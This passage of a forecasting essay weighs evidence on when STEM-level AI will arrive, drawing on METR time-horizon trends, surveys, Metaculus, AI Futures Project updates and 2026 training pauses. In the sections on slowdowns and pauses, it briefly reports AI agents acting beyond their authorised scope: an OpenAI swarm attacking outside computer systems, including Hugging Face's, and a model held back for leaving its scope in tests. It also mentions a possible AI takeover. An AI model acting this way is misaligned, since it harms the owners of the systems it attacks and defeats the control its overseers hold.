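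Longer thinking has a different drawback because it adds to the cost of every run. When OpenAI let its o1 model think for 100 times longer, accuracy on coding problems rose linearly while the cost rose exponentially. The system that produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof generated more than 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If progress depends on spending like that, an AI scientist might exist for years before it became cheaper than a human one.

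Epoch AI replies that inference, or running a trained model, doesn't stay expensive, because better models and chips make any given level of performance much cheaper within a year or two. This is a good answer to the worry that AI scientists will remain too expensive to use, but a weaker one to Ord's claim about the pace of progress, because the leading models always need the newest and most expensive methods. For a threshold like Bensinger's, which sets no limit on cost, the price matters mostly because it affects how much companies can spend on research.

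### How far a slowdown moves the date

A forecaster can include all this by letting the doubling time lengthen by a fixed share each year. Call the initial doubling time *D*, in years, and the yearly lengthening *g*. After *t* years, the doubling time is D(1 + g)^t. If the target is *n* doublings away, the wait is:

t = −ln(1 − n · D · ln(1 + g)) / ln(1 + g)

If the doubling time lengthens by 10% a year, it will be about 1.5 times as long after four years. At 20% a year, it will be about 2.1 times as long. These are close to the low and middle parts of the three-to-five-year range that 80,000 Hours gives for slower compute growth. The table applies both rates to METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. The target is still a working year of 2,000 hours.

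| Starting point | Initial doubling time | No lengthening | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | 4 months | July 2028 | October 2028 | March 2029 |
| 16 hours at 50% success | 7 months | April 2030 | May 2031 | August 2033 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | 4 months | April 2029 | November 2029 | October 2030 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | 7 months | August 2031 | November 2033 | 2053 |

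The projected date is as late as 2053 because the horizon approaches a ceiling if its doubling time keeps lengthening by a fixed percentage each year. With an initial doubling time of seven months that lengthens by 20% a year, the horizon can double at most about 9.4 times, and the target is 9.3 doublings away. At 21% a year, the horizon would never reach the target.

The same slowdown delays the fast trend by eight months at 50% success and the slow one by more than three years, because the fast trend reaches the target before the inputs run short. This result is more useful than the exact threshold, since it is not credible that a single percentage point separates 2053 from never.

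The effect is even clearer if progress stays at full speed until January 2029 and then slows abruptly. With a four-month doubling time, the 50% date doesn't change, because it falls in 2028. Even if two years' worth of progress then takes seven years, the 80% date moves from April 2029 to January 2030 at the latest. With a seven-month doubling time, the same slowdown moves the 80% date from August 2031 to March 2038, a month before Bensinger's original window closes.

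All these calculations leave out the help that AI gives to AI research, which speeds up progress. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The doubling time at one leading company may therefore be getting shorter for now.

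### What went wrong with biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. She first asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system with that year's methods. Nobody knew, so she used the human brain and its history as reference points, or "biological anchors". These ranged from the computation a brain does between birth and adulthood to the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, which is many orders of magnitude more. Between them were estimates of what it would take to train an artificial network that did about as much computation per second as a brain.

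Cotra weighted the anchors to get a probability distribution over the compute required. She then projected that better algorithms would reduce the requirement, chips would get cheaper, and companies would spend more. She took the chance of transformative AI by a given year to be the chance that somebody could afford the required compute by then. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

The parameter Cotra got wrong was the rate of algorithmic progress, which she set too low. The only study available when she wrote, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months, a gain of about 180-fold in ten years. After weighing reasons to go faster or slower, she chose a slower rate than the study's. At the rate 80,000 Hours uses for more recent models, the ten-year gain is 100,000-fold.

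The retrospective on Astral Codex Ten concluded that this one error had ruined a project whose other parameters were more or less right. Even if Cotra had rounded the study's figure up, her date would still have been far too late. The parameter was clearly too low, but that verdict is slightly premature, since transformative AI hasn't arrived and could in principle still take until the 2050s.

One reader suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's forecast in advance, and that if she had used a faster algorithmic trend, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader cited as evidence a later post in which Cotra moved her forecast earlier. She listed about five changes to the model, none of which simply raised the algorithmic rate, and said they came more from further thought than from events. The defence was that no better study had existed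 for her to use.

The reader's evidence shows that Cotra could have reached an earlier date in 2020 with reasonable assumptions, but not why she didn't. Forecasters now have more studies to choose from, but estimates of the same parameter range from 3x to 60x a year, so they have at least as much freedom to pick a convenient one as in 2020.

### Slowing down on purpose

Until 2026, forecasters could treat deliberate slowdowns as hypothetical. That August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, and Anthropic disclosed that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Reuters reported the same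 month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

None of this held back the best public models for long. By 19 November, when Zvi reviewed the week's releases, OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The pauses may have delayed both models, but apparently only by weeks or months.

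Dario Amodei wants a longer slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face. He proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress among democracies, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He said this would not mean halting training, and that even "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

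On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit both the pace of progress and the use of AI to improve itself. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, regulators could block a company from training a model if they judged the risk unacceptable. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.

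Without waiting for a law, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company has also held back the general release of some advanced models and will try a 14-day version of the waiting period. Smaller research projects are continuing.

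A six-week delay at one company postpones STEM-level AGI by at most six weeks, and not at all if a rival gets there first. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American company stopped and Chinese developers kept their pace, the first system would arrive only about six to twelve months late. The delay could be longer if Chinese progress depends on copying American models or buying American chips. But Amodei's upper figure of two years probably requires China's cooperation or much stricter export controls.

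The waiting period would have a larger effect than it seems to, because it would apply to each generation of models. If five generations separate today's systems from the threshold, waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 10 to 15 months in total. The delay could be shorter because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

Proposed limits should change a forecast only if companies have to comply with them. OpenAI proposed its own on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Its plan would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to decide when developers must prove that their safeguards are adequate. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the plan relies on agreement between companies, names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,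 has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those are large gaps, since reasoning has driven much of the recent progress.

Amodei's version would be legally binding if Congress passed it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). How much such a ban would delay STEM-level AGI would depend on how it defined superintelligence, since a machine can match a good chemist without being superintelligent.

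Even companies' existing commitments may be weaker than they sound. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators the same access that an employee would have. According to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have given them less, partly to protect trade secrets. If evaluators can't see what a company is training, rivals have little reason to trust that it has slowed down.

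### With and without a pause

Many forecasts of AGI are conditional, which means that they say what will happen if some assumption holds. In January 2026 Amodei said that AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years "if the exponential continues". 80,000 Hours gives its probabilities "absent a major pause". An unconditional forecast has to include the chance that the assumption fails:

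P(AGI by a date) = P(no pause) × P(AGI by then without a pause) + P(pause) × P(AGI by then with a pause)

80,000 Hours' figures give a 70% chance before 2036 without a major pause. If a forecaster thinks a major pause is 20% likely and would cut that chance to 30%, the unconditional probability is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. If a pause is 50% likely, the probability falls to 50%. Two forecasters who agree about the technology can therefore differ by 12 points because they disagree about how likely a pause is.

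The chance of a pause also depends on how fast AI improves. The pauses of 2026 followed a year in which agents became capable enough to break into real companies, and another rapid advance would probably bring stronger demands for regulation. Forecasters should therefore push back the earliest dates the most, instead of adding a year to every date, because fast progress is most likely to frighten people into acting. If progress slows by itself, governments will have less reason to intervene.

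Bensinger attached no condition to "5 years or 15", so the forecast is most naturally read as unconditional. If governments agreed in 2027 to a long halt and no STEM-level system appeared before 2038, his forecast would fail. He might still have been right about how close the technology was, but judging that would require estimating what developers could have built without the halt.

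## Checking the date against surveys and forecasters

The projections so far range from 2027 to the 2050s, depending on assumptions that nobody can test yet. One way to check them is against other people's forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, found that expert forecasts had moved over five years from around mid-century towards the near term. But these forecasts use different thresholds, and some depend on conditions that are easy to overlook.

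### AI researchers in December 2024

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. For the latest round, it emailed 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 responses. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports them. Taken together, the respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. In the 2016 survey, that date was 2061.

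AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and got a very different answer.

| Survey round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of automating all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Even the smallest of these gaps is odd if machines can do every task. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expected people to build machines that were better at everything and then leave them unused for generations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date to the time it takes to deploy a technology. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, so that explanation works only if many of them ignored the instruction. AI Impacts doesn't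 know why the gap is so large. One guess is that people who picture actual jobs notice difficulties they miss when they think about "tasks".

A forecaster who quotes only the 2042 date is therefore choosing one of two answers from the same group. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions and reporting a range. For the 2023 round, that gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Unlike a single year, this range shows how uncertain the researchers were.

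Only about 10% of the researchers replied, so those who did may not be typical. To limit this problem, AI Impacts pays respondents and keeps the invitation vague, so that people with strong views about AI risk are not especially likely to take part. According to its *FAQ*, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond to the 2023 survey, and they expected HLMI earlier. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less. Both biases probably make the survey's date too late. AI Impacts advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

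The age of the answers matters more. Respondents gave them two months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of one hour, and AI Impacts published them 21 months later. The median date for HLMI had moved earlier by twelve years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and by another five by the 2024 round. Nobody has asked the question again, and that trend is not a sound basis for putting today's answer in the early 2030s, because researchers who could predict that they would move their dates earlier next year ought to move them now.

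### A forecast with a condition attached

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel consists of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

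The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

It is easy to misread this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The 2050 date applies only to futures in which the panel agrees that AGI exists before 2100, and the median expert thinks there is a 20% chance that it won't. To get the overall chance, multiply the two:

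P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The expert panel's overall estimate therefore reaches 50% sometime in the late 2050s, not in 2050.

These figures are approximate because the two medians can come from different people. Suppose three panellists give chances of 50%, 80% and 95% that AGI arrives before 2100. If it does, they give chances of 50%, 30% and 90%, in the same order, that it arrives by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the panellists' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 24% and 86%, with a median of 25%. If the same six answers were paired differently, the median could be 48%. Multiplying each person's answers before taking the median avoids this error, but requires access to the individual answers.

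The panel's threshold also differs from Bensinger's. A system that excelled at chemistry but couldn't do a lawyer's job would not count, and neither would one that its developer kept private. OpenAI, for example, had not released the system that produced its Navier–Stokes proof. And the question is about agreement, which could come years after the first working system.

An earlier question caused a worse misunderstanding. It asked panellists what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's original report treated the answers as probabilities of each scenario, but they were forecasts of how the panel would divide. Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, and would answer 20% for rapid. The institute corrected the report after readers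 pointed out the error in comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Metaculus, a small poll and the companies

On Metaculus, anyone can make a forecast and update it at any time. In late July 2026, the median forecast from about 1,900 people was October 2032 for the first general AI system, as the site defines it. The median for the first "weakly general" system was August 2028. These forecasts are much more recent than AI Impacts' survey, but they still predate the Riemann proof. Metaculus scores forecasts, which gives people a reason to be accurate, but the forecasters are self-selected, and many follow AI closely because they expect it to matter. Neither question requires original research, so judged on reasoning alone, the 2032 date is probably too early for STEM-level AI. However, the general system must also assemble a model car, which pushes the date later.

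Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, conducted in early October. In it, 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and another 19% within three to five. Together these groups made up 66% after rounding, yet 52% of all respondents said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% therefore held both views, which means they expected the breakthrough within five years or thought it had already happened. The poll is too small and informal to carry much weight, but it suggests that not everyone who thinks current methods are inadequate expects a long wait.

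In August 2026, 91% of 1,334 Anthropic employees thought AI would make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Making one great discovery is easier than doing the work of a productive scientist, who has to keep making discoveries. Anthropic's employees have seen unreleased models, so they have better information than the public, but they also work for a company whose value depends on AI becoming extremely capable. Anthropic itself ran the poll of its staff.

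Company leaders have the same conflict of interest, and their statements are often goals instead of forecasts. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman called this an internal goal when he announced it in October 2025, and said the company might fail completely. A company can sensibly aim for a date that it has only a 20% chance of meeting. Amodei's January prediction that AI would soon overtake people was a forecast, though a conditional one. He has since asked governments to slow his own industry down, which is hard to explain as a way of impressing investors. That is some evidence that he believes his dates, though it doesn't make them more likely to be right.

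### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts and has revised them a lot. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research in 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were later.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Automated coding | 2027 the most likely year |
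| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 (Brendan Halstead) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's earlier modelling had, partly because the group now expected less help from AI in the years before then. Newspapers covered the delay widely. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* quoted Kokotajlo, who leads the project, as saying that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

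Three months later, Kokotajlo moved his date forward again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) includes among the reasons a faster doubling of METR's time horizon and a lower estimate of what an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo had thought it would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to lower that to one year. Lowering the requirement brings his date closer without any new measurement of the trend.

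By August the group preferred a different method, based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

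The starting value is very uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, and with that value the same calculation gives spring 2030. Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Using that figure and a doubling time of 3.5 months gives a date around May 2027. The range is only about three years wide, an advantage over the time-horizon method, where nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. Two other methods gave Kokotajlo roughly the same answer, though one relied on his guess about how much revenue an AI company would have by then.

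The latest change followed METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Within weeks, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather fire all its human researchers than replace its AI with a team of the world's best human researchers. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

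All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The group adopted this assumption for all its forecasts only in August, and admitted that some of its authors had until then assumed the opposite of what its documentation implied. Its dates from before and after the change may therefore not be directly comparable.

Other people changed their forecasts too. Paul Christiano, long known for expecting a gradual takeoff, now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also complains that METR had told people little beyond what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If he is right, part of the sudden change in November was a delayed reaction to old evidence.

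### Who has been right so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has been too cautious about benchmarks. In the spring of 2026, the institute asked the panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours, which was already most of the increase the panel expected by the end of the year.

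The experts' longer forecast looks worse. They gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, so a date in the middle of 2030 implies a doubling time of about 21 months, compared with the four to seven months METR had measured. The superforecasters said 2028, which is closer to the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

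The panel's 2050 date could still be right, since experts could be poor at predicting benchmarks but right that benchmarks are weak evidence about most jobs. But people who are consistently surprised in one direction should expect more surprises in that direction, and the panel has changed its mind slowly. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026, 74% changed their rating by no more than one point on a ten-point scale.

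The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expected faster progress than occurred. In August it compared its *AI 2027* scenario with events and concluded that progress was running at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Some of the scenario's events had not happened, including the Chinese government taking over the country's AI projects.

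In November the same group wrote that AI's acceleration of research was now five months ahead of the scenario. The August comparison covered many measures and the November one covered only that acceleration, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The November result also depends heavily on one estimate at one company. If the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, the lead probably disappears. Zvi reports that Kokotajlo had put only about a 4% chance on such fast progress. A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast and to doubt the model that produced such a low probability.

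Within the group, caution clearly helped in one case. Eli Lifland's model for *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for mistakes nobody had thought of. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later, his median for the harder milestone of a superhuman researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027.

### The case for a longer wait

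Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. One of his best-known arguments is that errors accumulate. If each word a model writes has a small chance *e* of making the answer wrong, and nothing corrects it, the chance that an answer of *n* words is right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% after 1,000 words and less than 0.01% after 10,000. He also argues that text contains too little about the physical world, so a machine has to learn how the world behaves from something more like sight and action.

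The results of late 2026 badly weaken the first argument. Claude could hardly have written 17 million lines of correct proof if its errors had kept accumulating. It used Lean to detect them, then fixed them. The argument still has some force in areas without such clear feedback. The second argument is almost untouched, because none of the year's great results required an understanding of spilled reagents or blocked filters. LeCun also has a commercial interest, since he now runs a company that is building an alternative to language models. Even if he is right about language models, AGI isn't necessarily distant, because somebody could find a better method soon.

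Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Asked what was holding agents back, he said, "Actually making it work" (FutureSearch, 2025). At Tesla he had seen impressive demonstrations turn into dependable products very slowly, because each step in reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, took about as much work as the one before. He also thought that agents couldn't keep learning on the job and were poor at writing unusual code.

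Karpathy's point about code has held up worst, since agents have now done all the engineering for new machine learning research. His point about reliability has held up well, since OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks between March and October 2026 while their failure rate on short ones barely improved. But his estimate of a decade, counted from October 2025, gives 2035, which is well inside Bensinger's window. Karpathy was arguing against people who expected AGI in a year or two, and he and Bensinger don't disagree.

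The same is true of Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI alignment researcher whose 2025 essay *A Bear Case* argues carefully against short timelines. He expected reinforcement learning to bring large gains where a program can check the answer and little elsewhere. He thought language models looked more capable than they were because people kept testing them on problems close to ones with known solutions. In his view they couldn't make real discoveries, so somebody would need to find a different approach. He didn't think many insights were missing, though, and his rough guess was 5 to 15 years.

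AI's mathematical results in 2026 count against Ruthenis's claim about discovery, particularly the improvement on the Riemann zeros, which James Maynard thought had needed a real new idea. But the results fit Ruthenis's claim about checking, because mathematics is the easiest science to check. The models' failure to design a single evaluation that METR's staff found useful also fits that claim. The strongest reason for Ruthenis to shorten his forecast now is that AI systems very good at code and mathematics could help people find the missing approach.

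FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the forecast behind *AI 2027*, thought superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. The others expected two or three years, so FutureSearch's estimate was still under ten. Clearly contradicting "5 years or 15" would require an argument that the obstacles will last into the 2040s, and none of these sceptics provides one. The best evidence for such a late date is the view of the expert panel, which has repeatedly underestimated progress.

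### One number for the window

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to take a weighted average of their probabilities. The calculation below uses five sources and is for the first working STEM-level system, with human technicians doing the physical work.

If chemistry is ten doublings behind software, the trend in time horizons gives dates of November 2031 and February 2036, without allowing for any slowdown in chips or staff. It seems reasonable to turn this into a 10% chance by April 2028, 40% by December 2031, 70% by April 2038 and 80% by December 2041.

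AI Impacts published estimates for only some years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, and the estimates for other years follow a straight line from there to 50% in 2042. The expert panel's figures come from the multiplication above, with straight lines between those dates too. For Metaculus only the median is fixed, and the other values are guesses about the spread. The AI Futures figures start from the middle of the group's 35% to 65% range and rise to 90% by April 2038, which is also a guess.

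The estimates from the trend, AI Impacts and AI Futures assume that nothing interrupts progress. Allowing for a 20% chance of a major pause, which would halve each probability, lowers the probabilities in those three rows by a tenth. The other two rows already include the possibility of a pause.

| Source | Weight | By April 2028 | By December 2031 | By April 2038 | By December 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
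| Time-horizon trend | 30% | 9% | 36% | 63% | 72% |
| Expert panel | 20% | 3% | 9% | 19% | 25% |
| Metaculus | 20% | 15% | 45% | 70% | 80% |
| AI Impacts | 15% | 12% | 21% | 36% | 45% |
| AI Futures Project | 15% | 45% | 72% | 81% | 83% |
| **Weighted average** | | **15%** | **36%** | **54%** | **62%** |

The trend gets the most weight because it rests on measurements. AI Impacts gets less weight than the expert panel because its answers are old, and the AI Futures Project gets less than its detail would otherwise justify because its dates have moved so much. Together, these weighted sources give a 54% chance of STEM-level AI by April 2038, when Bensinger's original window closes, and a 39% chance that it arrives within that window, which opens in April 2028. For a forecast of "5 years or 15" made in December 2026, the chance of arrival within the window is only 26%, because there is a 36%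 chance that the system arrives before the window opens.

Different weights change the answer a good deal:

| Weights | Before April 2028 | Inside the original window | After April 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 15% | 39% | 46% |
| Equal | 17% | 37% | 46% |
| Surveys: panel and AI Impacts 40% each, trend and Metaculus 10% each | 8% | 27% | 65% |
| Recent forecasts: AI Futures 50%, trend 30%, Metaculus 20% | 28% | 45% | 27% |
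| AI Futures alone | 45% | 36% | 19% |

The chance of arrival by April 2038 ranges from 35% for someone who mainly trusts the surveys to 81% for someone who trusts only AI Futures. Changing the threshold has a smaller effect. If the system has to operate its own equipment, and robotics delays the dates in the trend and AI Futures rows by five years, the weighted average for April 2038 falls from 54% to about 47%.

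The sources also share a lot of evidence. METR's measurements are the whole basis of the trend and an important part of the AI Futures forecasts, and many people on Metaculus read both. If those measurements are weaker evidence about science than they seem, the figures in three of the five rows are all too high. The expert panel and AI Impacts are more independent of METR, but their thresholds are broader than Bensinger's, so their figures are probably too low for this purpose.

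Giving all the weight to AI Futures makes an early arrival much more likely, but lowers the chance of arrival inside the original window from 39% to 36%. On that group's numbers, if "5 years or 15" is wrong, it is most likely because AGI arrives in less than five years.

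## Testing whether ability advances in jumps

All the dates in the previous sections are based on the assumption that ability follows a curve. If ability moves in jumps, a curve can fit well for years and then suddenly fail. Simple arithmetic can show whether an advance was a jump, but the answer depends on which quantity a forecaster measures and which curve they fit to it.

### Years of progress gained at once

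Fit a trend to the results from before the advance and use it to predict the value on the day of the advance. Then subtract the prediction from the actual value and divide by the yearly rate:

jump in years = (new value − predicted value) / yearly rate

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example of how to measure a jump in years of progress. The last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and records had been rising by two units a year, so the trend predicts 610 today. If the new record is 800, it is 190 units above the trend, which equals 95 years of progress at the earlier rate. For quantities that grow exponentially, the same calculation works on their logarithms.

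The choice of curve can change the answer enormously. The SS Great Eastern, a Victorian steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Compared with an exponential trend in the size of British warships, it was around 400 years early. But warship sizes fit a hyperbola better, which is a curve that shoots up towards infinity at a fixed date, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. (The hyperbola implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s. In fact, it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a larger one.)

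### What has jumped before

AI Impacts applied this measure to 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators. It called a jump large if it equaled at least a century of progress, and robust if the new value clearly broke with the earlier trend. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one jump that was both large and robust, and ten events caused these jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years gained |
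|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of an Atlantic crossing | 351 |
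| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives for their weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

On average, a trend had about one chance in a thousand of a large, robust jump in any given year. Over the fifteen years of Bensinger's forecast, that comes to about 1.5%. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower. But many of its trends cover centuries in which very little happened, and most of the jumps it found came after 1800.

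Famous inventions did not always cause large jumps. Penicillin produced none in American deaths from syphilis, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin produced at most a moderate one. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) found that trends in particular features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Features that were not the main point of an activity jumped more than overall performance did. This is mildly reassuring about AI, because general ability is what the leading companies are spending money to improve.

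Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends sharply changed their growth rate at some point, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards instead of a return to the old rate.

Four of the ten events concern crossing the Atlantic, and two of those show how steady progress can produce a jump. The first aeroplane, in 1903, flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner six years later. Planes then got steadily faster, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic because none could fly the necessary 1,600 miles. When a plane had the range, in 1919, it crossed about four times faster than the best liner, so sixteen years of gains in aeroplane speed showed up in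 the record all at once.

With missiles, a jump was even harder to avoid. An unpowered projectile must launch at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that anyone watching both trends could have predicted this jump.

### A finer measure for AI

Only two of the trends were about AI, and neither jumped by as much as ten years. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs' ratings rose so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out.

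This is weaker evidence against jumps than it sounds, because AI advances a great deal in ten years. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, an increase of 11 doublings. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months. A leap of the same proportion would take it from 16 hours to about 18 working years, but that would equal less than four years of progress at the recent rate, too little to count as even a moderate jump by AI Impacts' standard.

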